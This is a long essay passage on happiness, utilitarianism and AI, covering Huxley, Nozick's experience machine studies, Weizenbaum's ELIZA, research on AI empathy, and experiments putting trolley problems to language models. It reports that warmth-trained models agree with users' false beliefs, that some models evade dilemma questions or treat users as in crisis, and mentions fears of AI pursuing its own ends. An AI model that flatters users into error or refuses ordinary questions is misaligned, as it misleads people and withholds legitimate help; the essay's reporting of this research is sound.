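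In *Utilitarianism*, Mill kept happiness as the goal but argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He considered one pleasure higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any quantity of the other. This is why he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

Mill's revision answers much of Carlyle's complaint, because poetry and friendship now count for more than comfort. But it also makes pleasures much harder to add up, since two pleasures don't fit on a single numerical scale if no quantity of one can match the other. Critics also ask why Mill's judges prefer poetry. If they find it more pleasant, the difference in quality seems to be a difference in quantity after all. If they value it for some other reason, pleasure is no longer the only thing that matters.

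### Mustapha Mond and John

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers of the World State have organised everything around happiness, which Gradgrind neglects. Technicians grow people in bottles, in five castes, and deprive the lowest-caste embryos of oxygen so that they will be content with dull work. Recorded voices teach children in their sleep to like their place in life. Adults have secure jobs, plenty of sex and no families, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness.

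John grew up outside this society, on a reservation in New Mexico, with a volume of Shakespeare. After his mother dies from taking too much soma, he throws a hospital's supply of it out of a window, and the police bring him before Mustapha Mond, one of the ten World Controllers. Mond, who has also read Shakespeare, admits that *Othello* is better than the state's own entertainments but says nobody could write it any more, because tragedies need unstable societies. He says the state gave up great art for a society in which people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get".

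When John asks why the state doesn't make everyone a member of the highest caste, the Alphas, Mond describes an experiment in which the Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on Cyprus and left them to run the island. Nobody wanted the menial jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed 19,000 of them. The survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

Mond restricts science as well, since a discovery can upset a stable society. He was once a gifted physicist and gave up research to govern. Earlier in the novel he bans a biology paper because it might persuade readers that life has some purpose beyond happiness, such as expanding knowledge, even though he thinks this may well be true.

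John then argues that courage and self-denial are worth having and that people cannot have them without something to endure. Mond replies that heroism and nobility are "symptoms of political inefficiency", since a well-run society never needs them. John says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming "the right to be unhappy". When Mond adds the right to grow old and ugly, to go hungry and to catch typhoid, John is silent for a long time and then claims them all.

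John's answer works better for one man than for a society. He can accept typhoid for himself, but he has no obvious right to accept it for somebody else's child. Mond's weak point is his assumption that people must choose between contentment and everything else John wants. The Cyprus experiment doesn't show this, because the state had bred and trained its Alphas to expect other people to do the chores, so their failure is little evidence about ordinary people. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted giving John only two options and sketched a third, a community of free people living by a "Higher Utilitarianism" in which happiness would come second to a spiritual purpose.

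The World State is much more utilitarian than Gradgrind's school, but a strict utilitarian would still find fault with it. Its motto is "Community, Identity, Stability", and Mond often seems to want happy citizens mainly because they do not revolt. The state also holds the population at two billion. Under total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness, it should have checked whether the planet could support more happy people.

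A mild form of Huxley's worry now comes up in the AI industry. When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and watching AI-generated videos, in September 2025, Altman wrote that he could easily imagine it degenerating into a feed of "slop" tuned to keep people watching. Such a feed would satisfy wants that it had helped to create, as the World State does. But unlike the World State's citizens, Sora's viewers were not bred to have those wants, and they can delete the app.

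### The experience machine as an argument

Huxley relied on his readers to feel that something was missing. Robert Nozick turned a similar feeling into an argument against hedonism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The user of his experience machine, described earlier, floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. In a later version the user enters for life and forgets having done so. The argument, in a form close to the premises that Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out, has five steps:

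1. If only the feel of our experiences matters to our wellbeing, a life in the machine would be better for us than an ordinary life.
2. Most reasonable people would refuse to enter, even when told to ignore their duties to others and the risk of a breakdown.
3. The best explanation is that living in the real world matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them.
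5. So wellbeing does not consist only in how experiences feel.

The fourth step is the boldest. Most people also value wealth, but that doesn't make wealth good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Anyone with a better explanation of why people refuse the machine can challenge it.

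The leading alternative explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar and then let them swap. Only about one in ten did, although roughly half should have preferred the other item. Entering Nozick's machine means giving up the only life one knows, so the same bias could explain why people refuse.

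Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, tested this by reversing the story. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, he told students to imagine that their whole life so far had been a computer program and asked whether they wanted to return to reality. He told some students nothing about their real life, some that they were prisoners in a maximum security jail, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

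Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave one group of first-year students Nozick's original story and another group a new story. In the new story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must now choose permanently between his life in the machine and his life outside it. The students had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, went back to asking people about their own lives, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

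| Version of the choice | Participants | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original machine | 79 students | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really a prisoner | 24 students | 13% |
| Already in a machine, really a rich artist in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
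| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online participants | 90% |
| Own life, machine much more enjoyable | 140 online participants | 58% |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 online participants | 32% |

### What the experiments do to the argument

The Monaco result is the most awkward for Nozick. Those students could have had a life that was both real and glamorous, and half of them still turned it down. A preference for the familiar explains this more easily than a love of reality or a love of pleasure does. The group had only 24 students, though, so the true figure could easily be as low as 30% or as high as 70%. Summaries sometimes quote the 13% figure alone, but it comes from the prison version and mostly reflects people's dislike of prison.

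Weijers's comparison is firmer, but status quo bias explains only part of it. Responses to Nozick's story and to the happier Boris differ by about 40 percentage points. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to making both lives equally familiar. Many people refused in the original story for other reasons. According to the encyclopedia's account of the study, about a third of the students who chose reality had rejected some part of the set-up, for instance because they worried that the machine would break.

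People may also be holding on to something worth keeping, because leaving a lifelong simulation means losing everyone they know, even if those people were never real. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) offers this as a rival to the bias explanation, and the results with family and friends support it. The share of participants choosing reality fell from 58% to 32% once they heard that the people they loved had gone. A wish to keep one's family is not obviously irrational. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends the bias explanation and adds aversion to risk.

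None of this shows that hedonism is true. Cosker-Rowland points out that students who sent Boris into the machine may have valued reality, but less than a great deal of extra pleasure. When the two lives were equally pleasant, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. The encyclopedia's objection is that participants couldn't call the two lives equally good. This is weaker than it seems, because they also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, so even someone who was almost sure that only pleasure matters would choose it in case reality matters too.

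The experiments suggest that most people give reality some value but will trade it for enough happiness. This isn't enough to refute hedonism or to support Nozick's confidence that people would refuse the experience machine. Readers of *Brave New World* are right to put little weight on the fact that the World State's citizens would vote to stay as they are, given how the state raised them. But readers are comparing the World State with the life they are used to, so their own horror deserves some suspicion too.

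Soma differs from Nozick's machine in that people who take it usually go on living among real people and objects. In 2018, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a closer equivalent to soma, a pill that would make life feel better without replacing it with an illusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 53% of their participants accepted the pill, while 29% accepted the machine. The public may find a society of soma users less repellent than Huxley expected.

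### Utilitarian replies to Huxley

The World State is harder for preference utilitarians to reject than Nozick's machine. Its citizens do have what they want, because the state designed their wants to match what it could supply. A preference utilitarian who counts actual desires would have to approve of it. The usual remedy is to count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and free from manipulation. That may work for an Alpha who has never been allowed to read *Othello*. It is much less clear how to apply it to an Epsilon, whose brain the state damaged before birth, because there was never an undamaged adult with wishes to consult.

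Objective-list theories avoid the problem. Under these theories, some things, typically including knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. By that standard the World State fails badly, however content its people are. A consequentialist can add up these goods across people much as Bentham added up pleasure. But somebody has to write the list and then tell contented people that their lives are going badly. An objective list also does not answer Sissy Jupe's objection, since a theory that adds up friendship and knowledge can still justify sacrificing 25 people for a large enough total.

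The British philosopher David Pearce defends engineered happiness. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using drugs and genetic engineering to abolish suffering in humans and eventually in other animals. In his essay *Brave New World? A Defence of Paradise-Engineering*, he argues that Huxley made universal happiness look bad by describing a poor version of it, in which soma dulls people and the World State keeps them childish and incurious. In the real world, unusually cheerful people are often energetic and curious, while depressed people tend to withdraw. Pearce thinks better biotechnology could strengthen curiosity and love as well as pleasure.

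Pearce proposes "gradients" of wellbeing rather than constant, equal bliss for everyone. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but their worst feelings would be more pleasant than today's best. A disappointed scientist would still have a reason to try another experiment. This is a good answer to Mond, who assumed that happiness required giving up science and art.

It is a weaker answer to John. If a man's child died and he became only somewhat less blissful, many people would doubt that he had loved the child. Pearce can reply that grief is worth having only while death and loss are unavoidable, that people who value it would not wish more of it on their friends, and that nobody consents to their current genes either, including genes for chronic pain or depression. The proposal still depends on science that does not exist, and on whoever controls the technology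 wanting people to be curious as well as happy. Mond could have made his citizens more curious but decided not to, because contented people were easier to govern.

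## Joseph Weizenbaum's case against machine judgment, and today's warm chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became worried by watching people use a program he had written, whereas Dickens and Huxley invented the societies they warned about. He built the program, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* calls it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum set out his case against machine judgment in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Today's chatbots sound far more sympathetic than ELIZA, which seemed sympathetic but understood nothing, and people disagree about how much the new ones understand.

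### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA's users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the replies came back on the same paper. The program's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, a psychologist who let patients do most of the talking.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method in the hope that readers would think they could have written the program themselves. ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords and gave priority to those with a higher rank. Every keyword came with templates for taking a sentence apart and rules for reassembling the pieces. One of his examples was the sentence "It seems that you hate me", which fits this template and rule:

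(0 YOU 0 ME)

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

In the template, 0 matches any number of words, so the sentence splits into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The 3 in the rule stands for the third piece, "hate", so the reply is "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would turn "It seems that you photograph me" into "What makes you think I photograph you", because it doesn't depend on the verb's meaning.

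If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a noncommittal reply or went back to an earlier remark. In the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, a user mentions that her boyfriend made her come here, and much later types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA asked whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program had only failed to find a keyword and retrieved a stored phrase, though the question looks perceptive.

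Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without losing the patient's trust. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, who then credits the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight.

### Why the users alarmed him

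People quickly became attached to ELIZA, including some who knew it was a program. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, quotes his later admission that brief contact with a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The reaction of some psychiatrists also disturbed Weizenbaum. In 1966 Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that a computer system of this kind could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had taken for granted that helping people with their troubles meant trying to understand them, and these professionals seemed ready to give that up. But he did not take Colby's reason seriously enough. Many hospitals were short of therapists, and some patients would have had no treatment without a machine.

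### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum's argument was about which tasks people ought to hand over to computers, not how intelligent computers could become. He saw no way to put a limit on their intelligence in principle, as he reminded a critic in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976).

Weizenbaum's case rests partly on how people learn. A person comes to understand grief or shame by growing up in a family, with a body, among people who will die. A computer has to get its knowledge some other way, so Weizenbaum concluded that its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and might get some of them right, but he thought they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

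He also distinguished deciding from choosing. If someone keeps asking why a program did something, the explanation goes back through how its instructions branched and ends with "Because you told me to". An explanation of a human act can end with "Because I chose to". A navigation app can decide which road is faster, but the driver chooses whether to visit her mother. Weizenbaum thought that people in a great many jobs also decide all day without choosing anything.

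The distinction is less secure than it sounds. People get their values from parents, schools and temperament, which they didn't choose, so a stubborn questioner could keep asking why after "I chose to." Large language models also fit Weizenbaum's description badly, since nobody writes their branches by hand and they sometimes refuse instructions. But there is still a practical difference, because the driver can change her mind about what matters to her, and her mother can hold her to account if she never comes.

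Weizenbaum's broadest complaint was that instrumental reason had pushed out every other kind of reasoning, which he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarises one of his examples. Some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not feel that a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as a technical alternative. Utilitarianism is not to blame for that proposal, because a utilitarian would have had to count the farmers who stepped on the mines and ask whether the war was worth fighting at all.

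Weizenbaum's claim about judges conflicts with utilitarianism. If sentencing by a program led to less crime and less suffering overall than sentencing by judges, a utilitarian would want courts to use the program. Weizenbaum thought the basis of a sentence mattered as well as its results, which is closer to deontological ethics.

### McCarthy's hostile review

John McCarthy named the field of artificial intelligence and ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In his book, Weizenbaum singled out McCarthy for criticism, quoting his question about what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a 1976 review, and the two men argued about a draft of the review over the computer network that spring.

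Parts of the review were unfair. McCarthy connected the book with the New Left and with academic politics at MIT, tactics that Weizenbaum called "simply indecent". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) conceded that the New Left remark was not central. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy had also listed among the book's main points a claim it does not make, that computers cannot reason as powerfully as humans.

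McCarthy was right that Weizenbaum's book was vague. Weizenbaum had called certain kinds of research "obscene", including connecting an animal's brain to a computer and using computers to replace human functions that involve respect, understanding and love. McCarthy asked for a definition, and asked how a graduate student could be sure of not doing such research. Nursing and running a library both involve respect and understanding, and Weizenbaum gave no test for which parts of such jobs a computer may take over.

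McCarthy also argued that when a program gives wrong answers because someone put wrong assumptions into it, the fault lies with the assumptions, not rationality. That is true, but office staff may be unable to read or change the program that contains those assumptions. Weizenbaum had written in 1972 that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who lost his parole hearing because of a risk score, was in a similar position, even though the formula was simple.

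McCarthy disputed the claim that computers must remain alien by citing people who are both deaf and blind and still come to understand the world much as others do. They show that a mind can manage without much of the usual sensory input. But unlike computers, they get hungry, and most of them were loved as children, so the comparison is weaker than he thought.

Weizenbaum and McCarthy were closer on psychotherapy than they realised. Weizenbaum said that lobotomy "cures" some disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality does not cure them. Both men were judging a treatment by what it does to the whole person. McCarthy thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but he saw nothing immoral in attempting one with the precautions that medicine uses to test for benefits and side effects. Weizenbaum feared that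 patients would come to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the damage to human culture would be enormous. McCarthy had the stronger argument here, because Weizenbaum was predicting side effects with little evidence. But McCarthy's test has a gap, since a trial that measures patients' symptoms for a year would not detect a slow change in how a whole society thinks about people.

Other readers were kinder. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as "a mosaic of well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading". Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory praised McCarthy's review but tried to separate Weizenbaum's good points from what he called shrill accusations. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) argued, "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment", that the cultural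 gulf between a computer and its client would make the computer unsuitable as a psychiatrist or judge. This argument is easier to defend than a moral one, but it would stop applying if the gulf closed. He also insisted that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, at least until somebody knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

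The philosopher Shannon Vallor shares Weizenbaum's concern about how machines affect people's idea of themselves. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the influential AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". That view implies that being human consists of performing tasks, only more slowly than a machine, and Vallor thinks this devalues human agency. OpenAI's charter reflects the same attitude. It defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which omits everything people do for one another unpaid.

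Bengio's use of "superhuman" is easier to defend than Vallor allows. He uses it to warn that humans could lose control of AI, and a system could outwit people without being better than them in any other way. Chess programs have played at a superhuman level for decades, and few people think less of themselves for it. Vallor's complaint is much more convincing as an objection to valuing people by their output, a habit Dickens was already attacking in 1854, than as a claim that the word "superhuman" makes anyone treat people worse.

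She also writes that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning it has no experiences. That may be true, but no one has established it, and Olah, for one, leaves the question open.

### How people rate machine empathy

Two studies suggest that people don't necessarily see AI as cold. In one, medical professionals compared doctors' and AI's answers to questions from a Reddit forum without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and also found the AI's answers more empathetic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) reports that outside raters judged AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders.

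Those raters were onlookers, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied people who received the empathy themselves and could choose its source. In one scenario, participants imagined going to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were truthful, and the AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated each reply for qualities such as compassion and for how comforted it made them feel.

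| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Human deck chosen | AI's lead in ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online participants | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated online writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

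In a fourth study, 148 people described situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them. Wenger and colleagues conclude from the four studies that people prefer to get empathy from humans, but that when they choose AI, they rate its replies higher.

In the first study, five research assistants each had the hard job of writing 40 replies to imaginary strangers, and the AI's lead was far smaller when the human replies came from better writers. None of the replies came from a friend who had known the father. Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so they may have picked the AI for situations where its kind of reply worked best.

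Other researchers varied the label separately from the text. In one experiment, participants described a complex situation in their lives and received a reply written by a human or an AI, with a label that could be false. They felt more heard and understood by the AI's replies, but an AI label lowered their ratings. When the labels were accurate, the two effects roughly cancelled out and participants felt equally heard by humans and AI, according to the paper on third-party evaluators. Wenger and colleagues describe another experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers assigned the labels at random. Participants found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. Even then, the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathetic they found it.

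This could be prejudice, but it may also be reasonable. A letter of condolence shows that somebody took the time to think about the reader, and it suggests that they might help again. The same words from a machine are not evidence of either. But people are not very good at judging effort. Participants in Wenger's first two studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had.

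### What happens when developers train for warmth

Companies increasingly build chatbots to sound warm, and doing so can make them less truthful. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They trained each model on 3,667 exchanges in which they had rewritten the chatbot's reply to sound warmer while keeping its content. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers.

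The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for plain questions. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users' mistakes sycophancy. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the work, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one called coughing "an interesting response".

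Extra training of any kind might have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point drop. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest did worse on one, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

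*Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). It covers models from 2024, and the researchers trained them only for a warm style. A developer could also reward accuracy, so a kind chatbot need not be unreliable. But people often soften hard truths for their friends, and a model that learns to write like a friend may pick up that habit too.

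These results are a problem for anyone who mainly fears coldness. The cold models were better to ask about a heart attack, and the warm models fell furthest behind the originals with sad users, who presumably wanted kindness most. A good doctor can be both kind and honest because she wants the patient to recover and will accept being disliked for it. Training a model to talk like a kind person does not give it that aim.

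### Yudkowsky and Soares on cold, logical AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI could kill everyone, but they do not expect it to be cold. In *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, part of the book's online supplement, they reject the idea that AIs must lack some crucial spark. Human thought runs on chemistry without resembling chemistry, and they see no more reason to expect an AI's thinking to resemble what people associate with computers.

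They worry that an AI may do the same work as a person in a very different way. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov without having his kind of thoughts. They add that the difference is harder to see when an AI is imitating humans. A chatbot's friendliness is therefore weak evidence that the system producing it resembles a friend.

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Weizenbaum set no limit on machine intelligence and thought it would be alien. He wanted to keep computers out of courtrooms and consulting rooms. But Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful enough AI would pursue ends of its own that leave no room for people, and barring it from a few professions would not prevent that.

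### When the machine sounds kind

Suppose a health insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment and uses a chatbot to tell her. The chatbot is gentle and unhurried, and talking to it makes her feel better. The studies of AI empathy suggest that this could easily happen. That comfort would be a real benefit, and a rushed employee might not have provided it.

To care about her, the chatbot would have to want things to go well for her and act on that even when it was inconvenient, for instance by telling her that the refusal looked wrong. Nobody has shown that chatbots want anything in this sense, and the experiments on warmth show that a model can come to sound warmer while becoming less honest. The insurer's human staff might not care about her either, and an employee who reads from a script and can't change anything is little better than ELIZA.

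The woman could accept all of this and still complain. Somebody should be able to tell her why the insurer refused, listen to her objections and reverse the decision if she is right. A kinder chatbot doesn't meet that need, and it could make things worse, because someone who feels heard is less likely to ask who is in charge.

Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility still holds however warm chatbots sound, but it justifies a narrower rule than the one he wanted. He would have kept computers out of judging and therapy altogether, even where they got the right answer. Accountability requires only that a particular person has the authority to overrule the machine and enough time to use it. An official who has to approve 300 recommendations a day is responsible for them in name only. A hospital that met both conditions could reasonably use a program that was more accurate than its doctors.

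## Trolley problems: whether people expect utilitarian machines, and whether models are utilitarian

Weizenbaum feared that machines would judge people on a basis no human should accept. Researchers have since tried to find out what that basis would be, mostly by using trolley problems. They have measured whether people expect machines to be utilitarian, whether language models are utilitarian, and whether talking to a utilitarian model changes the user.

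### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone at a lever can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge so that the stranger's body stops the trolley. Philosophers call such cases sacrificial dilemmas. Philippa Foot published an early version of the switch case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge.

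In both cases one person dies instead of five, so if nothing else is at stake, a utilitarian pulls the lever and also pushes the stranger. Many deontologists pull the lever but refuse to push, usually on the grounds that the death on the side track is only a side effect. The rescue would still work if the person there jumped clear, whereas the footbridge rescue depends on using the stranger's body as a means of stopping the trolley.

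Most people also react differently to the two cases. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, asked 1,008 British adults about stories with the same structure. About 70% favoured the sacrifice when the death was a side effect, and 42% when it was a means. The footbridge is therefore a better test of whether a person or a machine is utilitarian. Saying yes to the lever is weak evidence, because most people who reject utilitarianism would say yes too.

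Even the footbridge dilemma may not measure how utilitarian someone is. The Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane objects that accepting a sacrifice is different from caring equally about everyone. Utilitarianism departs from ordinary morality in at least two ways. It permits harming an innocent person for a large enough benefit, which Kahane and his colleagues call instrumental harm. It also requires people to give a stranger's interests the same weight as their own or their family's, which they call impartial beneficence. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures the two separately. One of its statements on impartial beneficence is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when effective charities could use it.

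Philosophers who accept instrumental harm usually accept impartial beneficence too, but among the general public the two are only weakly related. People who approve of instrumental harm tend to score higher on psychopathic traits and lower on concern for others, while the reverse is true of people who approve of impartial beneficence. Someone who would push the stranger may therefore care a great deal about the five, or may just not care much about the stranger, and only the second attitude is cold. Giving half of one's salary to malaria charities also follows a utilitarian principle, impartial beneficence, but hardly anyone fears a future in which many people do that.

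### What people expect of a machine

Myers and Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom to learn how people would react to AI systems that give moral advice. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance.

In the first study, participants read two dilemmas and saw advice from either two humans or two AI systems, with the same justifications in both conditions. One dilemma was about smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding in a cellar, and another was about redirecting poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one. The effects were small. Participants trusted the AI advisors less (a standardised coefficient of 0.12, where 1 would be a full standard deviation), were less willing to rely on the AI later (0.25), and blamed people more for following its advice (0.22).

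The content of the advice mattered more. Participants trusted utilitarian advisors less when the victim was used as a means, but more when the death was a side effect (interaction coefficient 0.58). This was partly because people trust advisors they agree with. After Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted advisors who refused the sacrifice slightly more in both kinds of story (0.09).

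The second study, with 1,030 people, used Kahane's distinction. Some of its stories were about helping instead of killing. An engineer had to choose between a week building houses for a charity and a week with her lonely, housebound mother. A father could give his savings to an anti-malaria charity or help to buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Only 22% of participants chose the impartial option in these stories, such as helping the charity, while 45% accepted killing one person for the greater good in the killing stories.

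AI advisors again received less trust (0.29), and so did utilitarian advisors of either kind (0.42). After adjustment for agreement, the distrust of utilitarians disappeared for impartial beneficence but remained for instrumental harm (0.11), where it was stronger toward human advisors than AI advisors. Human advisors may have lost more trust because their utilitarian advice was less expected. Participants' surprise ratings showed that they expected utilitarian advice more from AI and non-utilitarian advice more from humans (an interaction of 0.65).

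In the last two studies, participants had to guess which advisors were machines. The first, with 189 people, used the crying baby dilemma again. One advisor always refused to kill the baby. Another changed its mind for a relevant reason, when the number of people in the cellar rose from five to 100. A third changed its mind for an irrelevant one, when the killer would use a pillow instead of his hand. Participants most trusted the advisor that always refused and thought it the most likely to be human. They thought the one swayed by the pillow was the AI. The advisors' behaviour accounted for about a third of the variation in trust (a partial eta squared of 0.34) but very little of the variation in how human they seemed.

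None of those advisors was consistently utilitarian, so Myers and Everett added one in the final study. Its 377 participants read a story about a bomber who demands that an employee kill a colleague at random. 48.5% of participants picked the consistent utilitarian from the four advisors as the likeliest AI, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The advisor who never agreed to kill was the most popular choice for the human, at 38.2%. People tend to expect utilitarian machines, but about half the participants picked a different advisor, and the first version of the experiment suggests that many would pick an erratic advisor as the AI if none were consistently utilitarian.

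*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a much larger study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisors more than AI. The gap was larger when the advice was utilitarian. This fits poorly with the British finding that people held instrumental harm against human advisors more than against AI. The general preference for human advisors is well supported, but it is unclear whether people object to utilitarian advice more when it comes from a machine.

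People accept machines in some moral roles. Across five studies, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that consumers rated AI above humans when its job was only to uphold rules that somebody else had made, such as a company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. Consumers assumed that a human in this job might have ulterior motives and that software would not, so many saw the machine's lack of feeling as an advantage.

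### Whether models make the sacrifice

In 2025 Jürgen Pfeffer, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl asked whether a smarter ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian. They put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o, which answers directly, and o1-mini, which reasons before it answers. In the switch case, o1-mini answered that it would pull the lever 99% of the time, and GPT-4o 42%. In the footbridge case, o1-mini opted to push 40% of the time and GPT-4o never did. They suggested that models might become more susceptible to utilitarian reasoning as they got better at logic.

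The original experiment used only one wording, which began, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and several wordings. One version put "No" before "Yes" in the instructions. Another described the accident in full instead of calling it the Trolley Problem, and a third asked whether the act was morally permissible instead of whether the user should do it. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour of the sacrifice, out of 100 answers for each combination of model and wording.

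| Model | Case | Original wording | "No" before "Yes" | Accident described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Switch | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | Switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | Footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
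| o3-mini (reasoning) | Footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

GPT-4o's 14% mostly reflects refusals and evasions, which made up 69% of its answers to that wording, rather than a principled reluctance to kill. It said no in only 17%. When the question described the accident, GPT-4o chose the lever every time. Safety training probably caused the evasions, by making models wary of users who ask "Should I" about something deadly. In the original study, o1-mini even answered the footbridge question 28 times as if the user were in a real crisis, and pointed them to mental health services.

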